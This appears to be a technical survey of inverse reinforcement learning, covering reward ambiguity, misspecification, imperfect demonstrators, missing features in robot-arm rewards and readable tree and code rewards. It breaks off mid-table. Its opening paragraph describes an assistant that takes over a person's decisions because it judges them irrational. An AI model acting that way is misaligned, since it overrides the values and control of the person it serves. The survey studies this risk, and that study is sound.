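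An assistant that considers someone irrational has a reason to overrule them. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant maximising a person's supposed reward can do better by taking over the person's decisions if the person makes them imperfectly. If the supposed error was really a preference, the assistant would be overruling the person's values while appearing to serve them.

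### When the model is nearly right

Engineers usually have a partly correct model of the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two problems that can then arise. Partial identifiability is the basic ambiguity of rewards, which remains even if the model is correct. Misspecification means that the model is wrong.

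For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, they describe the first problem exactly. Two kinds of change to the reward leave behaviour the same. One moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. The other, called potential shaping, gives each state s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

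Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 in a tunnel and 0 everywhere else. The new reward adds 9 for entering the tunnel and subtracts 10 for leaving it. If the car leaves one step after entering, the loss of 10 is discounted to 9, so the two cancel. Neither kind of change affects the ranking of policies in that environment, so the ambiguity is harmless there. If the demonstrator always acts optimally, more ambiguity can remain, because the behaviour reveals the best policy but not how the others rank.

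The ambiguity becomes harmful when the discount factor is wrong. At γ = 0.95, the loss of 10 counts as 9.5, so the tunnel now carries a penalty of 0.5. If Φ were 1,000 instead of 10, the penalty would be 50. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can produce a reward very different from the true one. The difference can reach at least about 0.5 on a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 means that they rank them in opposite order. The same is true of any error in the assumed effects of actions.

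Small errors in the observed behaviour can also matter. A driver who takes the fast trip 51% of the time and one who takes it 49% of the time look almost the same, but they prefer different trips.

A wrong value for β is an exception. If a method assumes β = 1 and is given all of the erratic driver's choices, it will learn weights of (0.2, 0) instead of (1, 0). Both sets of weights imply the same trade-offs, so the assistant would still make the right choices. The 55% driver is ambiguous because the assistant has seen only one kind of choice.

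These theorems concern the worst case over a very wide range of possible rewards. Skalse and Abate suggest that a narrower range might avoid some of the failures, as long as it still includes the true reward. The experiments they discuss elsewhere had mixed results. Chan and colleagues found that wrong models of human behaviour can cause large errors in the learned reward, but that better models reduce them. Freedman and colleagues found that a wrong assumption about which options a person had can sometimes be catastrophic. An assistant that didn't know about the roadworks in the earlier example would make that kind of mistake.

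### The unused gym membership

Most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, with a factor of γᵗ for a reward t steps away. Behavioural research suggests that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, with a factor of 1/(1 + kt). Under hyperbolic discounting, a person can change their mind about which of two rewards they prefer simply because time passes.

In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining costs 1, exercising one step later costs 16, and the benefit one step after that is worth 30. Going home is worth 0. With k = 1, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. But once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

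The person's behavior then depends on how they deal with the conflict. A resolute person joins and exercises as planned. A naïve person joins and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. All three have the same reward function and discount in the same way. A method that assumed exponential discounting could explain the naïve person's behavior only as a random error or as a sign that they like having a gym membership.

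Skalse and Abate prove that even with the right model of discounting and unlimited data, the reward generally remains too ambiguous to show what the person would do if they discounted exponentially. This holds in almost every environment that ends after a limited number of steps, provided the reward function can take any form. An assistant that makes the normative assumption that skipping the gym is a failure of planning therefore can't work out from behaviour alone what the person would choose without that failure.

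### When a second expert helps

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned Cao and colleagues' result about two environments or discount factors into a condition that an engineer can check. They start from the rewards that fit a single expert:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

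Here λ measures how random the expert's choices are, T gives the probability that action a leads from state s to s′, and the sum is over all next states. The function v gives the long-run value of each state, and any choice of v produces a reward that fits the behaviour.

In a city with 100 states and four actions, v consists of 100 unknown numbers. A second expert in a different environment adds another 100. If both experts have the same reward, their two versions of r(s, a) must be equal for all 400 state-action pairs, which gives 400 equations for 200 unknowns. The reward is identifiable, apart from a constant, exactly when these equations have rank 199, which leaves one degree of freedom.

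Some features of the world make it impossible to identify experts' reward from their behaviour. If nobody's actions affect the weather, for example, no number of experts can show how much they like sunshine. But a planner may not need to know this, since Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which two experts' behaviour is enough to find the best policy in a third environment, even if their reward is not identifiable.

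All this depends on the experts having the same reward. Suppose the cautious driver, with weights (1, −2), and the hurried driver, with weights (1, 0), drive on different roads. One uses the ordinary road and the other uses the empty road, where the fast trip involves no close pass. A method that assumes a shared reward combines the data from both roads.

| Ordinary road | Empty road | Share taking the faster trip on each | Fitted weights |
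|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious driver | Hurried driver | 27% and 73% | (1, −2) |
| Hurried driver | Cautious driver | 73% and 73% | (1, 0) |

If the two drivers swapped roads, the method would infer a different reward for both of them. Either way, the inferred reward fits the data perfectly but is wrong for one of the drivers. With more equations than unknowns, usually no single reward would fit two drivers who want different things, but with limited data an engineer might dismiss the mismatch as noise.

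### Expertise measured against a shared goal

Methods for learning from imperfect demonstrators also assume a shared reward, for a good reason. They try to recover a skill from people who have each mastered only part of it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* assumes that demonstrator i acts on the reward

Rᵢ = (θ + εᵢ)·f

with a personal rationality βᵢ. The weights θ represent the true reward and εᵢ is the demonstrator's inaccuracy. But the same formula would fit a group of people with different values, in which θ is a reference point and εᵢ is what makes each person different. The mathematics doesn't distinguish an error from a preference.

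The data don't determine θ uniquely either. Adding a vector to θ and subtracting it from every εᵢ leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the learned θ depends on how training proceeds. Suppose nine hurried drivers and one cautious driver each make enough varied trips to reveal their weights. If everyone's β is fixed at 1, θ and every εᵢ start at zero, and training updates them with the same step size, θ ends up at about (0.91, −0.18). Under these weights, the fast trip is better for everyone. The cautious driver's dislike of close passes appears as an inaccuracy of −1.82, by far the largest in magnitude in the group.

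*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives each demonstrator a single expertise score, the probability that a recorded action came from the optimal policy. Its program, LEOS-IL, learns to predict which demonstrator performed each action. It uses the differences between demonstrators to separate good actions from bad ones, re-estimates each demonstrator's expertise, and repeats. In tests on four simulated robots, six demonstrators with expertise scores from 0.1 to 0.9 mixed actions from a fully trained policy with actions from an early version of it. On a four-legged robot, LEOS-IL earned a reward of 6,085, compared with 1,744 for the best competing method using the same data.

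The program sometimes gets the scores backwards, rating the best demonstrators as the worst. Pan and colleagues correct this by asking an expert to check five actions, though checking one works about as well. The reversal is a practical version of Armstrong and Mindermann's negated-reward problem, and the expert's answer acts as the normative assumption. Unlike the simulated robots, the drivers have no correct answer to check against. If the program separated their trips into fast and careful ones, the hurried drivers would have an expertise of 0.73 and the cautious driver 0.27, or the other way round, depending on which kind of driver checked the actions.

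In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues have the engineer set a limit on how far each demonstrator might fall short of the best possible result, rather than estimating expertise. The method keeps only the rewards that satisfy all of these limits. This works well when people know different parts of the same task. In one test, 20 simulated demonstrators each knew how to use one shortcut on a grid correctly. Going from one demonstrator to 20 reduced the shortfall of the true optimal policy under the learned reward from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

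Even with accurate limits, the method would reject the true rewards of both the cautious and the hurried driver. Each driver takes the worse trip, by their own values, 27% of the time and so loses 0.27 units per trip on average. If the engineer declares a limit of 0.27 for both, the method keeps only rewards that put the two trips within about 0.37 units of each other, but the gap is one unit in both drivers' true rewards. To keep the hurried driver's reward, the engineer would have to raise the cautious driver's limit to 0.73, in effect declaring that driver much less skilled. The limits would never openly contradict each other, because a reward that values all trips equally always satisfies them.

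Shah and colleagues make the opposite assumption, treating differences between groups as preferences and learning separate weights for each group. Such a method would capture the cautious driver's values, but it would also infer that a novice who never notices close passes doesn't mind them.

### Evidence from outside the original choices

If lack of skill only means more random errors, a second kind of choice can distinguish it from a difference in values. On the empty road, the erratic driver would take the faster trip 55% of the time and the ambivalent driver 73%. About 40 such choices would typically make the correct explanation 20 times as likely as the other. This test still assumes that everyone prefers more progress when there are no close passes, so a driver who likes to take their time would wrongly appear erratic.

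Observing more choices helps less when the errors are systematic, as they are for a novice who overlooks close passes on every road. Observing whether the novice's choices change with practice may help, since a habit that disappears as the driver becomes more skilled probably did not reflect a value.

An observer could also look at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing confidently, and Alice calls. Alice may want to win money and expect to because of the cards, or may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to because Bob seems confident. These goals are opposites, but they lead to the same call through different reasoning. If Alice estimates the chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is high, money is the likely goal. A record of where drivers look could provide similar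 evidence. Someone who checks the mirror and overtakes anyway has probably not forgotten about close passes. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn that an observer still has to know what the steps in someone's reasoning mean.

An engineer could also measure a driver's skill on tasks with an agreed goal, such as parking, and assume that the driver makes similar errors elsewhere. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues studied how to learn a model of people's behaviour separately from their reward, but Skalse and Abate report that Shah's team met significant practical challenges.

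The assistant can also ask the driver about their values. Answers are not perfectly reliable, since even question order can change how people describe their values, but they can provide information that the choices lack, and they let the driver reject a wrong diagnosis. A method that estimates expertise has already calculated how each person differs from the shared reward. An assistant could use that difference instead of discarding it as an error, by telling the cautious driver that they seem to mind close passes much more than other drivers do and asking whether that is right.

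That question only works if the model includes what the driver cares about. Suppose another driver always takes the quieter trip, and on both roads the faster trip happens to be quieter on 55% of days. This driver takes the faster trip 55% of the time without ever making a mistake. But if the model includes only progress and close passes, the driver's choices will look erratic, and data from more trips will strengthen that conclusion.

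## A robot arm that lacks a feature its user cares about

A missing feature made the driver who preferred quiet trips look erratic. A missing feature is harder to notice when it usually occurs together with a listed one, because IRL then gives the missing feature's weight to the listed one, and the learned reward can fit every choice.

Suppose a robot arm carries coffee across a table. Its user assigns a reward of 1 to quick delivery, −3 to passing over a laptop, and 0 to a slow detour around everything. The engineer's feature list includes speed and passing over a bowl, which the user doesn't care about, but not passing over the laptop. In the demonstrations, the bowl always stands next to the laptop. The user takes the direct path 73% of the time when the table is clear and 12% of the time when the bowl and laptop are in the way. Weights of 1 for speed and −3 for passing over the bowl fit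 these choices exactly.

| Under the direct path | True reward of direct path | Learned reward of direct path | Robot's choice | User's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | Direct | 0 |
| Bowl and laptop | −2 | −2 | Detour | 0 |
| Laptop only | −2 | 1 | Direct | 2 |
| Bowl only | 1 | −2 | Detour | 1 |

The robot serves the user well until somebody puts the bowl away, and then it carries coffee over the laptop. A weaker correlation between the bowl and the laptop would cause a milder error of the same kind. If the laptop had been present only half the times the bowl was, the user would have taken the direct path past the bowl 43% of the time, and the fitted bowl weight would be −1.3.

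Testing the reward on more choices at the same table would not reveal the problem. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses the term reward misidentification for a learned reward that predicts held-out preferences well but leads to poor behaviour once a program optimises it. Optimisation takes the robot into situations unlike those in the data, where the correlation may no longer hold. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) gives the example of a reward tied to a car's brake indicator, which lights up when the driver brakes but isn't the reason for braking.

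### Noticing a bad fit

Sometimes the listed features explain a person's behaviour so badly that the robot can detect the mismatch. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studied a robot arm that people could push while it moved. In one case, a person pushed the arm to keep a cup upright, but the robot had no feature for the cup's angle. It treated the pushes as evidence about the features it did have, changed how much weight it gave to distance from the table, and began to move unsteadily.

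Their remedy was to estimate the rationality β from each push and treat it as a measure of how well the features explain what the person is doing:

β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the listed features, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ sets how heavily effort is penalized. Someone who wants the cup closer to the table pushes straight down, so u and u* are almost equal and β is high. If the person is trying to straighten the cup instead, they push harder than the change in the listed features required, so β is low and the robot hardly changes its weights.

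This would not help with the bowl, because the wrong reward fits the choices perfectly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can sometimes explain a concern outside its list fairly well and treat the rest as noise. They expect that only much more varied input would reveal these cases.

### A missing feature and one that never varied

Suppose the engineer adds the laptop to the list of features, but the bowl still always stands beside it. The demonstrations then determine only the sum of the two weights, here −3, as with any two features that always occur together. A few demonstrations with the laptop by itself would determine each weight separately. If the laptop were missing from the list, those demonstrations would contradict the learned reward, but adjusting the weights could not correct it.

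A listed feature can also vary a great deal without the demonstrations revealing its weight, because the demonstrator was busy with something else. Keeping a mug upright, low and away from people is hard enough without watching the laptop as well. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, call a feature underspecified if the demonstrations give too little evidence about it, whether the cause is inattention or a lack of suitable situations. They model inattention by giving each feature its own rationality:

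P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁w₁f₁(τ) + β₂w₂f₂(τ) + …)

The program can infer only the products β₁w₁, β₂w₂ and so on from the data, so it cannot distinguish a user who cares a lot about the laptop but gives it little attention from one who cares a little and gives it full attention. If the user ignores the laptop completely, its β is zero and every possible weight fits the data equally well. Uneven attention can therefore distort the trade-offs that the program infers, unlike a wrong value for a single shared β.

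### How the robot finds what to ask about

Merker and colleagues look for neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations. Someone who takes care to keep the mug upright will hold it at nearly the same angle every time. If the same person isn't thinking about the laptop, the mug may pass 10 cm from it in one demonstration and 45 cm in another.

Some features naturally vary more than others, so the researchers first simulated demonstrators who cared about different combinations of features. This showed how much each feature typically varies when a demonstrator optimises it and when they ignore it. The program compares the variances in the real demonstrations with these two reference distributions and uses Bayes' rule to find the set of features the person most probably neglected.

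The test is less useful for a feature that the setup held constant, because such a feature varies little whether or not the person cares about it.

High variance doesn't show whether the person forgot about the laptop or doesn't mind it, so the robot asks. It fills in a template that begins "I am uncertain how to handle [feature]" and then requests a demonstration focused on that feature. The program then refits the reward, treating the new demonstrations mainly as evidence about the named feature and the old ones as evidence about the rest. In simulation, this recovered the true reward faster than asking about features chosen at random.

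### Twelve people and a Franka arm

The researchers then tested the explanations with 12 people, who guided a real Franka robot arm by hand as it carried a mug. They told everyone the four objectives in advance: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from electronics and from people. Each participant gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, distance to a person and distance to the laptop, under all three conditions.

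| Condition | What the robot did before the demonstrations | Change in reward | Workload, 0 to 100 | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | Asked for a demonstration | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Rollout | Showed the path it would currently take, then asked | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Explanation | Named the neglected feature, then asked | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The explanations raised the reward by about 2% of the range of true rewards across the test trajectories. Without them, the extra demonstrations made the learned reward slightly worse. The differences in reward between the Explanation condition and the other two were statistically significant, but the differences in workload and preference were not.

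Most of the gain depended on how the program used the demonstrations. It applied the special weighting only in the Explanation condition, because only there did it have information about what people were focusing on. Without the weighting, the demonstrations from that condition changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as the others. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The study doesn't establish that the explanations themselves helped, though with 12 participants it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

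The explanations changed what people did. Participants overwhelmingly reported emphasising the named feature, whereas after watching a rollout they often misidentified the problem. But they interpreted the message differently. When the robot named its distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance and others moved the mug as far away as they could, so participants' average distances varied more than twice as much as in the Unguided condition. A user who is given only a feature's name knows what the robot needs to learn about, but not whether it needs to learn a direction, a limit or a trade-off.

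The robot always named the correct feature, so the study did not test the detection step on real people. The study also gave all participants the same objectives, so it measured how well they could teach an assigned reward. A user who doesn't mind the laptop might still steer around it out of politeness when asked to focus on it, and the program would give those demonstrations a high weight. Merker and colleagues suggest first asking whether the feature matters.

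### Asking for a choice instead

Someone who has already struggled to convey a feature may find it difficult to give another demonstration. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, a later study, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had the robot ask people to compare pairs of trajectories instead. The program keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the features people handled carefully, discards its estimates for the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then chooses the two trajectories whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty the most, and these tend to differ in the neglected features.

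In simulation, starting from these corrected beliefs increased the reward by an average of 13.0% after five questions, compared with a standard method that used the demonstrations as they were. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions.

Twelve participants then answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions, with or without the corrected beliefs and with or without an explanation. Participants who got an explanation were told which feature was neglected and asked to focus on it. The corrected beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward by about the same amount, and using both improved it by more than the sum of the separate gains. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the average workload from about 25 to 17. Physical demand was much lower than in the Franka study (3.8 compared with 31.7), but the difference in overall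 workload was not significant.

In simulation, when the demonstrator had neglected only one feature, the explanations helped at first, but the reward declined after more questions. If a user considers only the laptop when answering, the robot can't learn from that answer how much speed or height the user would give up to avoid the laptop. One participant noticed this and was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

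This is a serious limitation if users have different values. Suppose one person would accept a long detour to protect a laptop and another would accept only a short one. If they consider only the laptop, both will choose the path further from it. Later questions would have to include the other features again, which Merker and colleagues leave to future work.

Both studies also use a language model to remove irrelevant features before the robot asks anything. They prompt the model to judge whether "a typical human" would consider the feature necessary for the task, and to answer no if this is unclear. This saves most users from pointless questions about forks and apples, but the robot would never ask a user who does care about the fork.

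### Teaching a feature by hand

Neither kind of question can recover a feature that isn't on the list. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes early methods, from 2007 and 2010, that built new features by combining simpler hand-written ones. Deep IRL later let a neural network construct features from raw positions, but it needs many varied demonstrations, because a flexible network can fit a few demonstrations in many ways. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), people taught the missing feature directly. When β is low, the robot asks for feature traces, in which the person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to one where it is weak. Each point on a trace should have more of the feature than every later point, so a trace of 39 points,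 the average in the experiments, provides 741 comparisons for training a small neural network. Twelve users with technical backgrounds taught three features in simulation with ten traces each. The rewards built on their features were closer to the true rewards than those deep IRL learned from an expert's demonstrations. But the researchers had told the users which features to teach, and warn that someone may not know how to demonstrate a concern as abstract as comfort.

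### Editing the list in words

A user can often describe a missing feature in one sentence. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which chooses features based on language and learns their weights from demonstrations. The user watches the robot and types a correction. A language model can then add features, generalise them (from laptops to all electronics, for example), and remove any that seem irrelevant. It also writes the code that computes any new feature. Maximum entropy IRL then fits the weights.

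The researchers tested all seven combinations of edits on a small grid where the robot had to avoid hazards such as a hot stove. They compared FLEX with a method that only adds features, one that starts with a long list and only removes them, and one that asks the language model once for a new list. The table shows four of the combinations. A score of 1 means the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst.

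| Method | Add | Generalise | Remove | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds only | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Removes only | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Single request | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The individual edits were fairly reliable. The language model made the wrong decision in 8.6% of additions, 5.7% of generalisations and 3.8% of removals, with 105 separate trials of each.

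In a longer test with a simulated arm, a correlation hides a missing feature. Someone puts a phone next to a laptop that the robot has learned to avoid. The robot's path avoids both, so the user is satisfied, although no feature represents the phone. When the laptop is gone, the robot carries coffee over the phone. The user objects, and FLEX widens the laptop feature to cover electronics. The missing feature came to light only through this failure, just as the robot in the earlier example would have needed someone to put the bowl away.

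Language helps with the repair because the user can give a reason. In the researchers' description of the scene, the laptop and the phone are both labeled "metal" and "electronic". A robot couldn't infer which property mattered from paths around them alone, but if the user mentions spilling coffee, "electronic" becomes far more plausible.

Twelve people corrected a simulated arm over five stages with each of three methods. They rated FLEX significantly better at performing the task, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended changes than the method that only adds features. Its advantage over the method that only removes features was significant only for understanding intent. The researchers assigned the preferences, as in the studies of targeted questions.

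FLEX uses language only to identify which features matter. If a user asks the robot to stay even further from the laptop, FLEX does not increase the weight on distance from the laptop, so the user has to show that stronger preference through demonstrations.

A language model can also guess the reason from demonstrations. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) have one compare a user's demonstrations with ordinary shortest paths and describe the intent behind the difference. When the robot meets a new object, the model decides whether it plays the same role as a familiar one. If the intent is to pack art supplies, modelling clay plays the same role as a paintbrush, so the old reward applies. This automates the kind of matching that Oliveira and colleagues did by hand when they moved from onions to money. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, *GIFT* worked better than matching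 objects by appearance or by name. But the model still has to guess the intent, since someone who packs a paintbrush and a sketchbook may want all the art supplies or only what they need to paint a picture.

### Which kind of feature suits an unusual user

The three approaches divide the work differently between the engineer, the user and the language model.

| | Hand-written features | Features learned from traces | Features edited in language |
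|---|---|---|---|
| User's effort | None, until a feature is missing | About ten guided movements per feature | A sentence per correction, plus demonstrations for the weights |
| Data needed | Few demonstrations if the list is right | Traces for each new feature, then a few corrections or demonstrations | Few demonstrations once the list is right |
| Readability | Good | Poor without a picture of what the network learned | Good, if the code matches the name |
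| Unusual concerns | Only those the engineer foresaw | Any that the user can show and the sensors record | Any that the user can name, unless the language model overrules it |

Hand-written features are a good choice for a narrow task where users' concerns are predictable. Even then, a feature can measure something other than what a user would expect from its name. In a kitchen test with a knife, Merker and colleagues measured the distance to the stove from the centre of the cooktop, so the arm could pass close to the stove's edge and still count as fairly far away.

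Learned features are harder to inspect. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) learn each user's weights from rankings of robot movements, using features that may come from a neural network. They point out that users do not directly observe these features, so the system can adapt to a person without being able to show them what it has learned. In the study of feature traces, people could at least check the feature they had taught, because they saw a three-dimensional picture of it.

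For most users, editing the list in words seems the best compromise, because it takes little effort and leaves a list they can read. It is less dependable for unusual concerns. The FLEX researchers warn that the language model's common sense works for widely held preferences but breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones. Current tests may not reveal how often this happens. For example, the benchmark in *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has 312 robot tasks for personalisation, but it covers only preferences that people can express in language and a program can score.

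Suppose a user wants the robot to keep its distance from a wooden bowl that belonged to a grandparent. The language model can add a feature for the bowl, but FLEX describes the bowl only by properties such as "wooden", "round" and "dishware", which don't explain the concern. If the model generalised the feature, the robot might avoid every wooden object. The model might also delete the feature later. In the researchers' example, the correction "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" leads FLEX to remove a bowl feature that the user did not mention. That edit is fine if the user never cared about the bowl, but this user does, so the robot should show the proposed edit and let the user reject it before it takes effect.

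## Readable models of demonstrators: decision trees and rewards written as code

A user can reject a bad change to a robot's reward only if they can read the reward. A weighted sum of named features is easy to read, but most modern methods use neural networks, which have no short list of weights to check. Some researchers have looked for models that are nearly as flexible as a network but still readable. Two of the main candidates are decision trees and computer programs.

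### What neural networks gained and what they hid

A weighted sum treats each feature separately. If a driver minds close passes only in the rain, no weights on close passes and on rain can represent that, so the engineer has to add "close passes in the rain" as a feature. In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) built an extreme case called Binaryworld, a grid where every square is red or blue. The features are the colours of the agent's square and the eight around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of these nine squares are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. In a weighted sum, each extra blue square changes the reward by the same amount on average, so the reward can't go up at four and down at five. A neural network trained on 128 demonstrations reproduced the pattern accurately.

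In another test, Wulfmeier and colleagues gave the network only the contents of each square instead of a feature list, and it learned the spatial features that an engineer would normally supply. This took more demonstrations, but with enough of them the network did almost as well as with ideal hand-made features.

The drawback of a reward network is that researchers have to probe it to find out what it rewards. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* used saliency maps, which show how much the reward changes when part of the input changes, and hand-made inputs that might never occur naturally. The maps are good for suggesting what a reward depends on. Hand-made inputs can test those suggestions but take longer to prepare. A driver would need an expert to apply either method.

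### One tree for everyone, with an input for each person

Paleja, Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling*, wanted to learn from the people who assign staff and tasks in factories and hospitals. These experts each use their own rules of thumb, so two shifts in the same ward may run differently. The researchers trained one decision tree for everybody, with an extra input called an embedding, a list of two or three numbers describing the person.

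All the embeddings start the same, and nobody has to choose a number of clusters. Training adjusts each person's embedding and the shared tree together so that the tree better predicts that person's actions. A second model estimates the embedding from the predicted actions, which encourages the tree to use it. For a new person, the program starts with the average embedding and updates only that embedding after each action it observes.

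An ordinary decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions. This makes it hard to train by small adjustments, because moving a threshold slightly usually changes no answers. A differentiable tree gives each answer a probability instead:

P(yes) = σ(α Σⱼ ψⱼ(βⱼxⱼ − φⱼ))

The inputs xⱼ include the embedding, and each bracketed term represents a possible question about one of them. The weight ψⱼ sets how much that question counts, α controls how sharp the answer is, and σ converts the total into a probability. Each leaf holds a probability for every action. The tree's prediction is the average of these probabilities across leaves, weighted by the chance of reaching each leaf.

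After training, the program converts the model into an ordinary decision tree. It keeps only the most important question at each node and the most probable action at each leaf, and it makes every answer a definite yes or no.

This can change decisions. Suppose a taxi driver in a village is deciding whether to leave for the city. The original tree combines how far the wait for a passenger exceeds 30 minutes, with a weight of 0.6, and how far the traffic delay falls below 20 minutes, with a weight of 0.4. If the wait and the delay are both 35 minutes, the total is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−15) = −3, so the driver should probably stay. The converted tree uses only the wait, which is over 30 minutes, so its decision is to leave.

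Paleja and colleagues measured how often the trees predicted the demonstrator's action correctly.

| Test | Best comparison method | Personalised tree | After conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple choices with two hidden rules | 56.1% | 97.3% | 96.1% |
| Simulated scheduling of 20 tasks | 52.4% | 96.1% | 99.7% |
| Taxi decisions | 76.7% | 88.2% | 77.7% |

Conversion lowered accuracy slightly in the first test and raised it in the scheduling test. In the taxi test, it removed nearly all the benefit of personalisation, measured against the best comparison method, a differentiable tree without embeddings. An ordinary tree trained from scratch with the learned embeddings as inputs scored 87.9% on the taxi test but only 32.9% on scheduling. A readable tree can therefore be about as accurate as the original, but neither way of producing one was reliable. The taxi test also favoured trees, because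 its data came from 70 decision trees that people had written, and real drivers may not decide that way. Readable components can also reduce accuracy in language-model rewards, which a later section covers.

Twenty university students then worked out by hand what a converted tree and a neural network would do. They rated the tree as more interpretable, worked faster with it and made fewer mistakes, and all three differences were statistically significant. But the researchers had chosen the smallest models that could do the task and rounded the numbers in them to the nearest quarter. The taxi trees could have up to 128 leaves, and the study doesn't show that people could follow a tree that large.

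The embedding is another obstacle, because a question such as whether its second number is above 0.4 means nothing to a reader. Each person's embedding is fixed, so an engineer could replace such questions with their answers and show that person a smaller tree that uses only named features. However, the embedding has to come from the unconverted model, so nobody can easily check why the system gave that person that tree.

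### From what people do to what they want

Paleja and colleagues' trees describe a policy, so we can't tell from a rule such as "leave after 30 minutes" whether the driver wants more money or hates sitting still. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) used the same kind of tree to represent the reward and trained it on pairwise comparisons.

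One test was CartPole, a standard task in which a cart has to balance a pole without running off its track. The true reward was 1 when the pole was within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre, and 0 otherwise. In the training data, the pole nearly always fell long before the cart reached the edge. The learned tree had only three questions, and they depended almost entirely on the pole's angle.

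Agents trained on this reward scored between 191 and 200 out of 200 from the usual starting position. When they started at the edge of the track, they scored about 8, compared with 172 for an agent trained on the true reward. A neural network reward failed in the same way, but the researchers could only find that out by training an agent. With the tree, they could see before training an agent that the cart's position was missing. The robot that carried coffee over a laptop had the same kind of fault, and a readable reward would have let its user notice, before the robot carried any coffee, that the laptop was missing.

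On harder tasks, the trees became harder to read, performed worse, or both. A deeper tree for recognising the digits 0 to 9 supported nearly optimal behaviour, but Kalra and Brown found it hard to interpret. On the Atari game Beam Rider, the typical score was 255 with a neural network reward and 95 with the best tree. That tree averaged over all its leaves, so a reader could not trace a reward to a few decisions. When the tree used a single leaf at a time, the score was 64.

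### How GRACE writes a reward

A program can express interactions between features, and its author can give everything a name. Language models have made such programs cheap to write. In earlier systems such as Eureka, a language model wrote a reward from a description of the task and revised it according to how well a trained agent performed. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, replaced the description with demonstrations. Their method uses evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidates, varies the better ones and discards the worst:

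1. The language model looks at some expert trajectories and writes a first set of reward functions in Python. The program also collects trajectories from an agent that acts at random, to serve as negative examples.
2. The program gives each function a fitness score, which is high if the function gives high rewards to the experts' states and low rewards to the negative ones.
3. It picks functions to improve, with probability proportional to the exponential of their fitness. For each one, the language model receives the code, some states that it scored badly and the rewards it gave them, and writes a corrected version.
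4. The program keeps the fittest functions and repeats steps 2 and 3, for up to 100 rounds.
5. If necessary, it trains an agent on the best function, adds the agent's trajectories to the negative examples and starts another search. This exposes rewards that an agent can satisfy without doing the task.

When a reward function identifies success correctly but gives an agent too little guidance along the way, the researchers ask the language model to make the reward rise steadily over an expert trajectory.

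The score in step 2 comes from an earlier neural method, AIRL. It treats the reward as part of a test for whether a state came from an expert:

D(s) = exp(r(s)) / [exp(r(s)) + π(a|s)]

Here r(s) is the reward and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. The fitness is the average of log D over the expert states plus the average of log(1 − D) over the negative states.

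### Results on three benchmarks

BabyAI is a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball". Sapora and colleagues used 20 levels, three of which they designed themselves so that the language model could not have seen them before. They compared GRACE with GAIL, which trains a neural network to distinguish the expert from the learner, and with an agent trained on the true reward. The table gives success rates for six of the levels.

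| Level | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
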